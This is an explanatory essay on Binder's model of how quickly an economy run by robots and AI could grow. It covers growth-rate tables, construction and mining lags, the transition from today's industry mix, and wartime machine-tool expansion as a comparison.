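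Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes a thousand trillion calculations a second. Since people work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, one server could replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 per worker. Binder says the server would pay for itself in about a week. On his figures it would take two to three weeks, since 130 workers on $70,000 a year earn $9.1 million, but the difference hardly affects the result.

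A robot and its computing would cost about $11,000 per manual worker. The United States has $34 trillion of private and public capital, or more than $200,000 for each of its roughly 150 million workers. Replacing a worker with a robot therefore adds about a twentieth to the capital that the worker already uses. Even if robots were free, the economy would still have to build the factories, roads and power stations they need, which takes up most of the time needed to copy the industrial base.

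A maximally growing economy would look very different from the present one. Binder's calculation gives these shares of output:

| Industry | Share at maximum growth | Share today | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 19.5% | 4.7% | 4.1 |
| Machinery | 17.1% | 1.1% | 16 |
| Primary metals | 6.7% | 0.6% | 11 |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4% | 1.0% | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 6.4% | 1.1% | 5.8 |
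| Motor vehicles | 6.2% | 1.8% | 3.4 |
| Robots | 1.4% | – | – |
| Data centres | 0.5% | – | – |

The first six industries make up about a tenth of output today and more than three-fifths in the growing economy. Construction has the largest share because buildings and other structures account for about half of all capital needs. Machinery's share grows the most because every industry needs machines, including the machinery industry itself. Metal producers supply both industries. Most of the output in the two-industry example was also machines, and none was for consumers. Binder warns against taking the percentages literally, since they use today's prices, and thinks the ratios are more informative.

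The shares of robots and data centres understate how much of the economy would serve them, because the table counts their motors, metal and chips under other industries. The shares are also uncertain, because nobody makes humanoids in large enough numbers for the official tables to include them. Binder therefore constructs a robot industry from existing ones. Its inputs are a weighted average of those used by makers of machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%), and its factories need as much capital as car factories. This average would not show a shortage of a single part, such as the reducers that limit humanoid production today. That probably matters little for steady growth, since the economy would have time to build enough reducer factories.

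### If robots or computing cost more

In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate at emergency utilization from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Binder writes that such a rise "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but a drop of about two-fifths is significant, even though growth would still be extremely fast by any historical standard.

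With free labour at emergency utilization, the payback time of the whole economy, 1/g, is 1/0.85, or 1.18 years. Including robots and computing at their expected cost raises it by about five weeks, to 1.27 years. At ten times that cost, they should add about 0.9 years, for a total of 2.1 years and a growth rate of 0.48, close to the 0.46 in the table. The same arithmetic suggests that with robots at $100,000, the price Davidson and Hadshar use, growth would be about 0.7 per year and the economy would still double in about a year.

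The amount of computing each worker needs is much more uncertain than the robot body. Binder puts the plausible range around Carlsmith's estimate at four orders of magnitude, so if the estimate is in the middle, a worker might need a hundred times as much computing. In Binder's figures, computing makes up a third of the capital that replaces purely physical work, and half if only half the work is physical. If it also accounts for between a third and a half of the five weeks, a hundredfold increase in computing would lower growth to around 0.2 per year and lengthen the doubling time to three or four years. A thousandfold increase would lengthen it to more than 20 years.

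These are rough extrapolations, but they suggest that the result depends more on the efficiency of AI than the tenfold test implies. Binder, commenting on LessWrong as djbinder, agrees that a cost a thousand times higher could be "a strong drag" on growth. He expects any drag to be short, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling. An AI built for one job, such as controlling an industrial robot that stacks boxes, may also need far less computing than a brain, because it doesn't have to write letters or recognise faces.

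Another worry is that chip production might not keep up. In the same discussion, Binder replied that chips are not a large part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If a chip factory takes a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. He acknowledged that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a weakness, because the most advanced AI chips need much more specialised equipment than most other products in their category.

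### The same calculation for other countries

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with free labour and current utilization. Ireland and the United Kingdom have the highest rates, 1.14 and 0.92, but he excludes Ireland because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere, which makes its output look too large for its capital, and the United Kingdom because he thinks its capital data are faulty. The other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Their average is 0.54, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years.

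The figure for the United States is 0.54 in this comparison and 0.61 in the main calculation. The international tables have only 45 industries, so they average fast-reproducing industries with slower ones. More detailed tables might raise the figures for other countries by a similar amount.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the American result is a quirk of American statistics. But doubling times differ widely even between Germany (1.8 years) and France (1.0 years), which use broadly similar technology. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in what their industries make, and some may come from how each country's statisticians value old buildings and machines. The sample doesn't include China, which makes more industrial goods than any other country.

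### What could be wrong with the numbers

The tables are in dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities such as tonnes of steel. Prices distort the result only if buyers pay different prices for the same product, or if one category contains very different products. Suppose the price of materials in the two-industry example doubles. Each unit of machines now takes 0.8 dollars' worth of materials instead of 0.4, but each dollar's worth of materials needs half as much capital to produce. The economy still has 200 machines and makes 100 a year, so it still grows at 0.4.

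The way the tables value old equipment may matter more. Binder uses the depreciated value of each industry's capital, so an old lathe counts for less than a new one even if it cuts just as much metal. A rapidly growing economy would have mostly new machines. Suppose the machines in the example work as well as new ones but appear in the tables at 60% of the new price. Their 200 units of recorded value would then correspond to 333 new machines, and an output of 100 a year could expand the stock by at most 0.3 a year instead of 0.4. The real error is probably smaller, because most machines become less productive with age, but it would still make the calculated rates too high.

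The capital data are also coarse. The figures for purchases cover 398 industries, but those for capital per dollar of output cover only about 70 broader ones, so each smaller industry takes its group's figure. Machine-tool makers, for example, get the same ratio of capital to output as the machinery industry as a whole. Machinery is one-sixth of the output of the fastest-growing economy, so better data on machine makers could change the result noticeably in either direction.

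Binder also assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods and only replaces its workers. If a mining company bought lunch for its miners, the estimate still counts those lunches as an input to the automated mine. Engineers chose the 2017 methods when labour was expensive, so they would probably find faster ones for an economy with plentiful robots. Both points suggest that the industrial base could grow faster than Binder estimates, but ore and fuel would become harder to extract, which would slow growth. The method also assumes constant returns, which means that an industry with twice as many plants makes exactly twice as much.

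Assuming no trade is realistic for the world as a whole. For the United States alone, it means the country would have to make everything it now imports. The tables record an imported part much like a domestic one, so the calculation implies that American firms could produce it with the average methods of the closest American industry. This may be optimistic for specialised products that only a few foreign companies know how to make. With trade, the country could import those products, though it would have to export something in return.

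The most important assumption is that industry already has all the capable AI it needs. The calculation includes the cost of running the AI but not of developing it, and it starts only when machines can do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation. The growth rate should therefore not be read as a forecast. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such rapid growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

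### Earlier estimates

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar result in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), using a standard growth model. In his model, machines are expensive at first, so they do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. Later they do most jobs. The economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence spreads and by roughly 43% a year afterwards, which would double it in about two years. This agrees with Binder's result to within about a factor of two. The agreement is encouraging but not precise, because Hanson chose cautious parameter values and his model treats all capital as the same.

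Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. In their formula for growth, g = sA − d, the two-industry economy has s = 1, A = 0.5 and d = 0.1, which again gives 0.4. The formula does not determine A, the number of machines that one machine can help to make each year. Binder's calculation can be seen as an attempt to measure A for a real economy, including all the machines in mines, smelters and power stations. *Part 1* cites Trammell and Korinek in support of a one-year doubling time, but their argument supports the mechanism more than that number.

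Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not independent evidence because both calculations use the same government estimates of American capital. Binder's result does show that counting the supply chain as well as factories need not make growth much slower. Including mines, power stations and roads increases the capital that an automated economy has to reproduce, but leaving out bakeries, shops and other consumer businesses reduces it.

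## How construction and commissioning delays slow growth

Binder's growth rates assume that new capital starts work as soon as industry makes it. In practice, steel may stand on a building site for a year before the factory produces anything. The construction lag is the time between committing materials and work to new capital and starting production with it. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, a two-year lag reduces growth by about 6%. An economy growing at 0.8 per year would expand almost fivefold in two years, so the same lag reduces its growth much more.

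### Growth with a delay

Binder illustrates this with a model of a single industry that makes its own capital. Each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, the industry reinvests all of it, and nothing wears out. If new capital starts work after a lag L, the capital that starts today is what the industry produced L years ago, when it had a smaller stock K:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L).

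In steady growth, K is proportional to e^(gt), so the earlier stock was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives g = a × e^(−gL), or

g × e^(gL) = a.

For a = 0.8 and a two-year lag, a guess of g = 0.5 makes the left side 1.36, which is too high. At g = 0.377 the left side equals 0.8, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.377, or 1.8 years. The table gives doubling times for other lags, and for capital twice as productive.

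| Lag | Doubling time, a = 0.8 | Doubling time, a = 1.6 | Reduction from doubling a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 50% |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 39% |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 35% |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 30% |

When the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, the growth rate is close to *a*, and more productive machines raise it almost in proportion. As the lag approaches or exceeds the doubling time, the lag matters more than productivity, because in the rearranged formula g = ln(a/g)/L, the lag divides the whole expression while *a* appears only inside a logarithm. With a two-year lag, *a* would have to rise from 0.8 to 3.4, more than fourfold, to double the growth rate. Doubling *a* while also halving the lag would have the same effect.

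Fast growth also justifies paying more to build faster. In an economy growing at 0.6 per year, capital that starts work a year earlier is worth e^0.6, or 1.8, times as much, so builders could spend up to 80% more to save that year. At 3% growth, they could justify only 3% more. Present construction times are therefore partly a result of slow growth, which gives builders little reason to pay for speed.

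### The effect on a whole industrial base

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds lags to his calculation for American industry, one for structures and another for equipment. The table gives growth rates at emergency utilization, with doubling times in brackets.

| Average equipment lag | No structure lag | 6-month structure lag | 1-year structure lag | 2-year structure lag |
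| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.68 (1.0 years) | 0.60 (1.2 years) | 0.49 (1.4 years) |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 (0.9 years) | 0.66 (1.1 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.48 (1.4 years) |
| 3 months | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 0.63 (1.1 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.47 (1.5 years) |
| 6 months | 0.64 (1.1 years) | 0.58 (1.2 years) | 0.54 (1.3 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |

A two-year lag on structures alone slows growth less than a two-year lag on everything, because the machines still start work sooner. Binder's preferred average lags are one month for equipment and six months for structures. After an allowance for costlier mining and energy, these lags lower growth from 0.70 to 0.59 per year at emergency utilization, and from 1.20 to 0.95 if every plant runs 168 hours a week. The percentage loss is larger in the second case, 21% instead of 16%, because the economy is growing faster.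 Binder concludes that the economy would still double in well under two years.

Binder's lags are averages for each unit of capital, not the full time from groundbreaking to opening. Builders commit materials gradually, so on a one-year project with even spending, the first materials go in a year before the structure opens and the last go in just before, for an average lag of six months. His six-month lag for structures therefore corresponds to about a year of construction. He thinks robot crews working day and night could finish structures in three to six months, for an average lag of two to three months.

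When spending is spread evenly over construction, capital is tied up for an average of half the construction time. Once the factory is complete, each month of testing delays all of that capital by a full month. A plant that takes a year to build and six months to commission therefore has an average lag of a year, with six months from construction and six from commissioning. If production then climbs steadily from zero to full capacity over another year, the plant loses half a year's output, which is roughly equivalent to a further six-month delay.

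### How long factories take

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, the usual example of rapid construction, took 168 working days from permitting to the final electrical work, according to the Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020*. At five working days a week, that is almost eight months. Binder also cites 168 days but treats them as about six months.

Other figures for the same plant are longer because they measure different stages. Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, but Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) gives ten months for construction. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025), the car factory went into operation in January 2020, about a year after groundbreaking. Tesla's nearby 200,000-square-metre battery plant took nine months from groundbreaking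 to operation. Tesla had received approval for the car factory in July 2018, Caixin Global (2021) reports, and the site was still empty the following January. The car factory therefore took about 18 months to go from approval to operation.

The factory also opened below full output. According to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, Tesla aimed to make at least 1,000 cars a week by the end of 2019 and to have capacity for 150,000 a year in 2020. A thousand a week is about a third of that capacity. Suppose Tesla spent evenly over ten months of construction, opened the plant two months later at a third of capacity and then raised output steadily to the full rate over a year. The average lag would be 11 months, made up of five months of construction, two of waiting and the equivalent of four months of lost output. That is nearly twice Binder's six months for structures, even though this factory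 was built exceptionally quickly. An AI-run plant might reach full output sooner because it would not have to train staff, but engineers would still have to find faults in the new production line.

Most factories take longer to build. Denain and Rivière say construction usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. Binder gives a range of one to two years for factories in general. Countries with similar technology appear to build at very different speeds, so much of the Western delay is probably not physical. Waiting for machinery can also delay a factory, since standard machines arrive within weeks but specialised ones can take more than a year.

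Converting an existing factory avoids the need for a new building. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. They give eight to ten months for Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, but this cannot be the length of a completed conversion. The car news site InsideEVs reported that the plant stopped building its old models in mid-December 2025, less than five months before Denain and Rivière published their study in April 2026.

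According to InsideEVs, Ford announced in August 2026 that it had completed the $2 billion conversion of its Louisville plant, less than a year after the old production ended. That is in line with the estimate. Demolition crews had removed 25,000 tons of old equipment, but the plant was not yet making Ford's new electric truck. Production is expected to start in 2027, more than a year after the plant built the last of the old models (Compton 2026, *Inside Ford’s $2B overhaul of its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant*).

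Another Ford conversion, at Oakville in Canada, took two years. Workers removed everything inside the plant and built a new metal-stamping plant on empty land nearby, according to HeadTopics' *Ford Oakville plant reopens to build Super Duty trucks after $5-billion retool*. A conversion can thus take as long as building a new Western factory when little of the old equipment is useful. Converting a working factory also loses the output it would have produced, so robot makers would lose less by converting plants that were already idle.

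### Permits, queues and physical work

A project's total delay usually combines construction with waiting for permits and equipment. How much each wait slows growth depends mainly on how much capital sits idle during it. A company that has only filed an application has committed little except land and some engineering work. It can apply early, and many companies can apply at once. A finished factory waiting for a licence has all its capital idle.

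In Shanghai, Tesla waited about six months between approval and construction, when it had little invested in the site. By October 2019 it was making complete cars on a trial basis but still needed its manufacturing licence, the American television programme Good Morning America reported. Tesla built the plant while it worked through the licensing requirements, so the construction and licensing delays overlapped instead of adding up.

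A manufacturer can make a large power transformer in about three months, but buyers may wait years for one because existing factories have too many orders. The lag in the growth formula should include the three months, but not the time an order spends in the queue before the manufacturer starts work on it. In steady growth, transformer factories would expand at the same rate as everything else, so the queue would not keep lengthening. The queue matters greatly, however, when demand jumps before suppliers have expanded. An otherwise complete power station is idle until its transformer arrives.

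Both studies and construction can delay a grid connection. In the United States, a developer may wait years while the grid operator studies a proposed power station and decides which lines and substations need upgrading. Better planning could shorten the studies, but somebody would still have to build the upgrades. A robot factory with its own generators could avoid much of the wait, but it would need enough spare capacity to cover breakdowns.

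Construction times for power stations vary widely. Builders can often complete a solar farm within about a year, while a large gas-fired station commonly takes two or three years and a nuclear reactor at least five. One section of a solar farm can also start generating power while crews build the next. A fast-growing economy might prefer solar farms even if a reactor produced slightly cheaper electricity, because the reactor would tie up capital for much longer.

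A critic of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate cited average times for opening a mine: more than a decade between exploration and a feasibility study, 1.8 years for construction planning and environmental permits, and 2.6 years for construction and production set-up. Only the last stage is mainly building work. Planning and permits take far less capital than construction, and companies could explore many deposits in parallel. But exploring each deposit involves rounds of drilling that must happen in sequence, because geologists need the results of one round to decide where to drill next.

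### Steps that more workers cannot shorten

Some delays would remain even with unlimited labour and no permit requirements. Concrete gains strength through a chemical reaction between cement and water. Heat and special mixtures speed up this reaction, but a larger crew does not. Builders can avoid some of the wait by using steel frames or by casting concrete parts elsewhere. Precast parts still need up to about two weeks to cure, but other crews can prepare the site during that time.

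Furnaces in steelworks and cement plants are lined with heat-resistant brick or concrete. Operators have to dry and heat a new lining slowly, because trapped water turns to steam and can crack it. Before normal production starts, chemical plants and refineries have to condition their catalysts, the materials that speed up reactions, under controlled temperatures and gases. Rushing either step risks damage that would take more time to repair than rushing saved.

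Learning to run a new process can take longer than any of these. A plant's yield, the share of its output that is good enough to use, often starts low and rises as engineers find the causes of defects. They have to run another batch to test each correction, so the time a batch takes limits how quickly they can learn. This especially slows chip plants, where a batch can take three months. AI could find the cause of a defect faster or test several corrections at once, but it would still have to wait for the batch to finish to see the results.

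Most of these steps take days, weeks or a few months. They make it unlikely that heavy industry could double in a few weeks with present methods, but they do not rule out a doubling time of about a year. A workshop that assembles simple machines may need only electricity and a level floor, whereas the refineries, smelters and chemical plants that supply it need long commissioning periods.

### Whether a three-year mine prevents one-year doubling

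The critic's underlying objection is that robot factories can't double every year if the mines that supply them take several years to build. The reply in the same discussion was that, if a mine takes three years to build, companies could open eight times as many mines after each three-year cycle, which is equivalent to doubling every year (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

The reply is right about steady growth. Suppose there are 100 working mines, their number has to double every year, and each new mine takes three years to build.

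| Year | Working mines | New mines started | Mines under construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 700 |
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 800 | 3,200 | 5,600 |

The 400 mines started in year 0 open in year 3 and raise the total from 400 to 800. No single project takes less than three years. But at every moment there must be seven mines under construction for each one in operation, so the economy needs far more capital than it would if mines opened immediately. If builders spend evenly over a construction time D, the total is

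(e^(gD) − 1) / (gD)

times the capital in working mines. The same formula applies to factories and power stations.

| Construction time | Capital needed at 3% growth | Capital needed when doubling every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.02× | 1.4× |
| 2 years | 1.03× | 2.2× |
| 3 years | 1.05× | 3.4× |
| 5 years | 1.08× | 8.9× |

If mines take three years to build, an economy that doubles every year needs 3.4 times as much mining capital as it would if mines could be built instantly. American mining companies hold more than a third as much capital as manufacturers, so the reply was only partly right that the extra mining capital is affordable because mines cost much less than other industrial capital.

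Binder's test of higher capital needs in mining gives an idea of the effect. Doubling them for all mining, including oil and gas, lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 per year, and a fivefold increase lowers it to 0.50. By interpolation, a threefold increase would lower growth to a little over 0.6, for a doubling time of about 1.1 years. Most of that reduction comes from oil and gas, where many onshore wells take months instead of years. A threefold increase for coal, metal ores and other minerals alone would lower growth only to about 0.74. Mines that take three years to build would therefore slow the economy noticeably, but would not raise its doubling time to three years.

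The doubling time can be shorter or longer than the lag before capital starts work. If all capital took three years to start work (*L* = 3) and *a* were 0.8, the one-industry formula gives growth of 0.31 per year and a doubling time of 2.2 years. With the same lag, the doubling time would be three years only if *a* were 0.46. When capital is more productive than that, the industry more than doubles during each lag.

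The critic also asked how anyone would finance so many mines if rapid growth pushed up interest rates. At an interest rate of 0.69 per year, money spent a year and a half before a mine opens has to earn back 2.8 times the original amount. Ore would become expensive relative to products that take less time to make, so manufacturers would have a reason to recycle metal or use less of it. Companies that own both mines and robot factories could build mines with their own machines and output instead of borrowing, but they would still give up whatever else those machines could have built.

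Somebody also has to forecast demand three years ahead, which is harder. Suppose mining companies prepare for a doubling every year, but the economy doubles only every 18 months. After three years there are eight times as many mines but the economy needs only four times as many, so half stand idle. If the companies instead expect a doubling every two years and the rest of industry is ready to double every year, after three years the mines can supply only about a third of the ore industry needs. Stockpiles would help with small forecasting errors, but not with one this large.

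Mining companies that have been through booms and busts might reasonably refuse to start four new mines for each working one before the demand exists. AI planners or long-term contracts could reduce the risk, especially if the same company controlled the mines and their customers. Neither would help if demand jumped without warning, as it might when robots first become capable. For the first three years, new ore could come only from existing mines and those already under construction, so this delay would slow the early build-up more than later growth.

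The reply also assumes that companies can build the mines at the same time. If a mine can't start until a new railway reaches the site, and the railway needs steel from a steel plant that is still waiting for a power station, the delays add together. Planners could shorten the total by starting all four projects together, timed to finish in the right order. But they would have to commit money to each before knowing whether the others would be ready, and a late power station would leave the steel plant, the railway and the mine idle.

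## How long the change-over from today's economy would take

An economy that doubles every year needs the right mix of industries as well as capable robots. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the American economy now. Machinery output would therefore have to go through about four more doublings than total output before steady growth could begin. Much of the country's existing capital is in houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which don't make machines. Binder therefore expects the first doubling of physical production to take several years and later doublings to take much less time.

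### An automated sector inside today's economy

Binder begins with a simplified case. Investors set up a fully automated group of factories that reinvests everything it makes and grows at a continuous rate g. The existing economy, with yearly output Y, stays the same size and contributes a share s of its output each year. The automated sector's capital K then grows by

dK/dt = gK + sY.

If the sector starts from nothing, after t years it has

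K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Let k be the capital it takes to produce one unit of output a year. Total output has doubled when the automated sector makes as much as the old economy, which happens when K reaches kY. The time this takes is

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s).

In the United States today, k is about 3. Americans put about 13% of national output into buildings, equipment and housing, which Binder treats as roughly the most the new sector could receive. With s = 0.13 and g = 0.6, gk/s is 1.8/0.13, or 13.8, and T is ln(14.8)/0.6, or 4.5 years. The table gives the first doubling for other values.

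| Share of output invested (s) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 5% | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 8.0 years |

The share of the old economy's output invested in the new sector matters little because the new sector builds most of its own capital. If the old economy invests 13% of its output for four and a half years, it contributes about 0.6 of a year's output, only a fifth of the capital required. If it invested a tenth as much, the new sector would need at most 3.3 more doublings to make up the difference, which would take 3.8 years at g = 0.6 and longer at a lower g.

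Two of these figures are questionable, and correcting them moves the estimate in opposite directions. Much of the 13% replaces worn-out capital, so the old economy would shrink if investors diverted all of it. If they could divert only 4%, the first doubling would take 6.4 years. But k = 3 describes an economy with much of its capital in houses and offices. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its own output must produce at least 0.6 units a year for each unit of capital, so its k can't be above 1.7. With both corrections, the first doubling takes about 5.4 years.

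A more serious limitation of the formula is that it lets investors turn money into whatever machines they want. A country can't convert services such as haircuts or restaurant meals into lathes, and if machine makers are already working at full capacity, extra money mostly raises the price of machines.

### A plan for 71 industries

Binder's second model tracks each industry's production capacity. It uses the US input-output tables for 2017, grouped into 71 industries because the more detailed version would take too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build for it. The planner can leave a plant idle if its product is worth less than the materials it uses.

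No industry can make more than its capital allows, and the planner can use only what remains of each product after supplying other industries, replacing worn-out equipment and serving consumers. In the basic version, consumption of every product stays at today's level, as do net exports. Production methods also stay the same, except that robots and AI replace human workers.

When the deadline is distant, the planner's ultimate goal makes little difference to what should be built first. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years and one who wants as much electricity as possible should both start by building up machinery, metals and construction, because that mix of industries multiplies fastest, and switch to shoe factories or power stations near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway, because a driver on a long journey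 takes the motorway even if neither town is on it. On a short journey the detour is not worthwhile. Similarly, a government that needed shoes or weapons within two years would leave the fastest-growing path early or never join it.

Machinery and metal production double within months in this model, because a growing economy needs far more of both than the United States now makes. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which are mainly electricity, take longest. Power stations require a lot of capital, and electricity is already a large part of the economy, so the planner gains less by redirecting resources to it. Binder uses utilities as his main measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy.

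The table shows how long each doubling of utilities takes if new capital starts work immediately. The last row gives the same 71-industry model's doubling time in steady growth.

| | Free labour, current utilization | Robots and computing at expected cost, current utilization | Robots and computing at expected cost, emergency utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
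| Second doubling | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Total for eightfold growth | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |
| Doubling time in steady growth | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

By the third doubling, the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix. Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months in total, whereas running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling by almost two years.

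Emergency utilization is a doubtful assumption for the first year or two, because the model starts with almost no robots and people would have to work the extra shifts until there were enough robots to replace them. The figures for current utilization may therefore be a better guide to the start of the build-up, and the figures for emergency utilization may be a better guide to its later years. Binder's figures for how long equipment runs now are uncertain outside manufacturing.

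At emergency utilization, the number of robots in the model passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. By then it is doubling about once a year. Binder finds this roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's study, which he cites for a plausible range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 after a jump in demand. But the model has no separate limit for reducers or other scarce parts, so the agreement is little evidence of whether suppliers could keep up.

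Dismantling old capital would speed up the change-over only slightly. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and healthcare. Binder lets the planner tear some of this down and recover part of its value as materials, machines or usable buildings. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner. The gain is small because people still use most of these assets, and a demolished house provides little that a steelworks needs.

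Postponing purchases of cars, appliances and other durable goods has a negligible effect in the model, because these goods make up less than 2% of consumption in its data. That share seems low for a country that buys so many cars. If the true share is higher, converting the factories that make these goods could help more than the model suggests.

### What delays do to the first doubling

Construction lags slow the change-over more than they slow steady growth, because each step in the supply chain has its own lag and has to wait for the step before it. Manufacturers may need new machine tools before they can make more turbines, and builders need the turbines before they can finish a power station. The model also starts with no suitable projects under construction, so nothing new opens until the first lag has passed.

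The next table combines lags with limits on saving. Saving here means the share of national output that goes into capital, including replacements. All the figures assume emergency utilization. Each cell shows the time until utilities have doubled, then the time until they have quadrupled.

| Limit on saving | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 / 3.8 years | 4.1 / 6.0 years | 5.6 / 7.8 years |
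| 50% of output | 2.6 / 4.5 years | 4.3 / 6.6 years | 5.8 / 8.4 years |
| 30% of output | 3.8 / 6.6 years | 5.3 / 8.5 years | 6.7 / more than 10 years |

With 50% saving and a half-year lag, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic. Tesla's unusually fast factory in Shanghai had an average lag of about 11 months on the assumptions in the previous section, so the one-year column may be more realistic for the first plants. In that column, the first doubling takes about six years and the second at least another two.

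In his published summary of this work, Binder says electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. That is a reasonable central estimate if builders soon work much faster than they do now. One-year lags would delay the fourfold increase from six years to about eight.

### How consumption slows growth

If consumption stays constant, people get none of the extra output. In the basic version at emergency utilization, the share of output going into capital passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, because production keeps growing while consumption does not. Binder doubts that people in any real economy would accept this for so long.

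He therefore tries two alternatives. In one, consumption grows at a steady rate, starting a year after the build-up begins. Several industries now sell all their spare output to consumers, so they need that year to expand. If there are no construction lags, the first doubling takes about 3.2 years instead of 2.4, even when consumption grows fairly rapidly.

The other alternative limits the share of output that people can save, as in the table above. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't grow any faster. If people consume 80% of output and there are no lags, utilities still double in under six years. In both cases consumption never falls below today's level, even if that means saving less than the limit at first.

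Once the economy has the right mix, consumption slows growth simply by leaving less output to reinvest. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and consumption would double at the same rate. Americans now consume about four-fifths of output, so cutting consumption to half of output would at first leave them worse off. After about 14 months, output would be 1.6 times as large and consumption would be back at its old level. After ten years, consumption would be 40 times as high as today.

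How much would people want to reinvest? *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses a standard economic formula for the growth rate that best satisfies people who care about consumption both now and later:

growth rate = (r − ρ) / η.

Here r is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures how much people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Suppose r is 0.7 and ρ is 0.02. If η is 1, the economy grows at 0.68 and doubles in about a year. If η is 2, it grows at 0.34, doubles in two years and reinvests about half of what it could. People who saw a serious risk of catastrophe would discount the future more. If that raised ρ to 0.2, with η still at 2, the doubling time would rise to 2.8 years.

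Binder doesn't apply this formula to the change-over, partly because nobody knows the right values. He also doubts it describes how people would save in an economy changing so fast. Countries in an arms race might reinvest nearly everything, while attractive new consumer goods or fear about the future would encourage people to spend more now.

### Machine tools and war production, 1939 to 1944

The American economy changed its mix of industries quickly during the Second World War, which allows a partial test of the model. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, reports that war output was less than 2% of national output in 1939 and 40% in 1944. Total output grew by 52% over those years. War output therefore rose more than 30-fold, doubling about once a year, while other output fell by only about 7%.

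Machine tools, such as lathes, grinders and milling machines, were an early obstacle. They cut the metal parts of other machines, including new machine tools. According to the American news magazine Time, industry needed only $100 million to $150 million worth of them in a normal year, but could not have made most of its products, including $2 billion to $3 billion worth of cars, without them. About 800 small family firms built the tools, largely by hand. Time's *Bottlenecks* reports that a specialized tool could take up to two years to build and that many of the firms had little capital to expand.

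The firms still grew quickly. Their deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, and their workforce from 43,000 to 110,000, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. The War Production Board, which directed American industry from early 1942, then asked them for $166 million a month, two-thirds more than they were delivering when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives slightly different figures from the trade association, with $775 million for 1941 and an expected $1.5 billion for 1942, which would be about ten times a normal year's output.

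| | Start | End | Average doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-tool deliveries | $200 million (1939) | $840 million (1941) | 1.0 year |
| Spending on factory construction | about $2 billion (1940) | almost $8.5 billion (1942) | 1.0 year |
| Aircraft produced in a year | 5,865 (1939) | 96,379 (1944) | 1.2 years |
| Total national output | 100 (1939) | 152 (1944) | 8.3 years |

The machine-tool figures are in dollars, so part of the increase may be higher prices. Even if none of it is, output doubled in about a year, whereas machinery output doubles within months in Binder's model without lags. The model combines machine tools with other machinery, as if a firm that makes pumps could switch to lathes without delay. Some substitution of this kind did happen. Time reports that companies in other fields used their spare tools to make parts for aircraft manufacturers.

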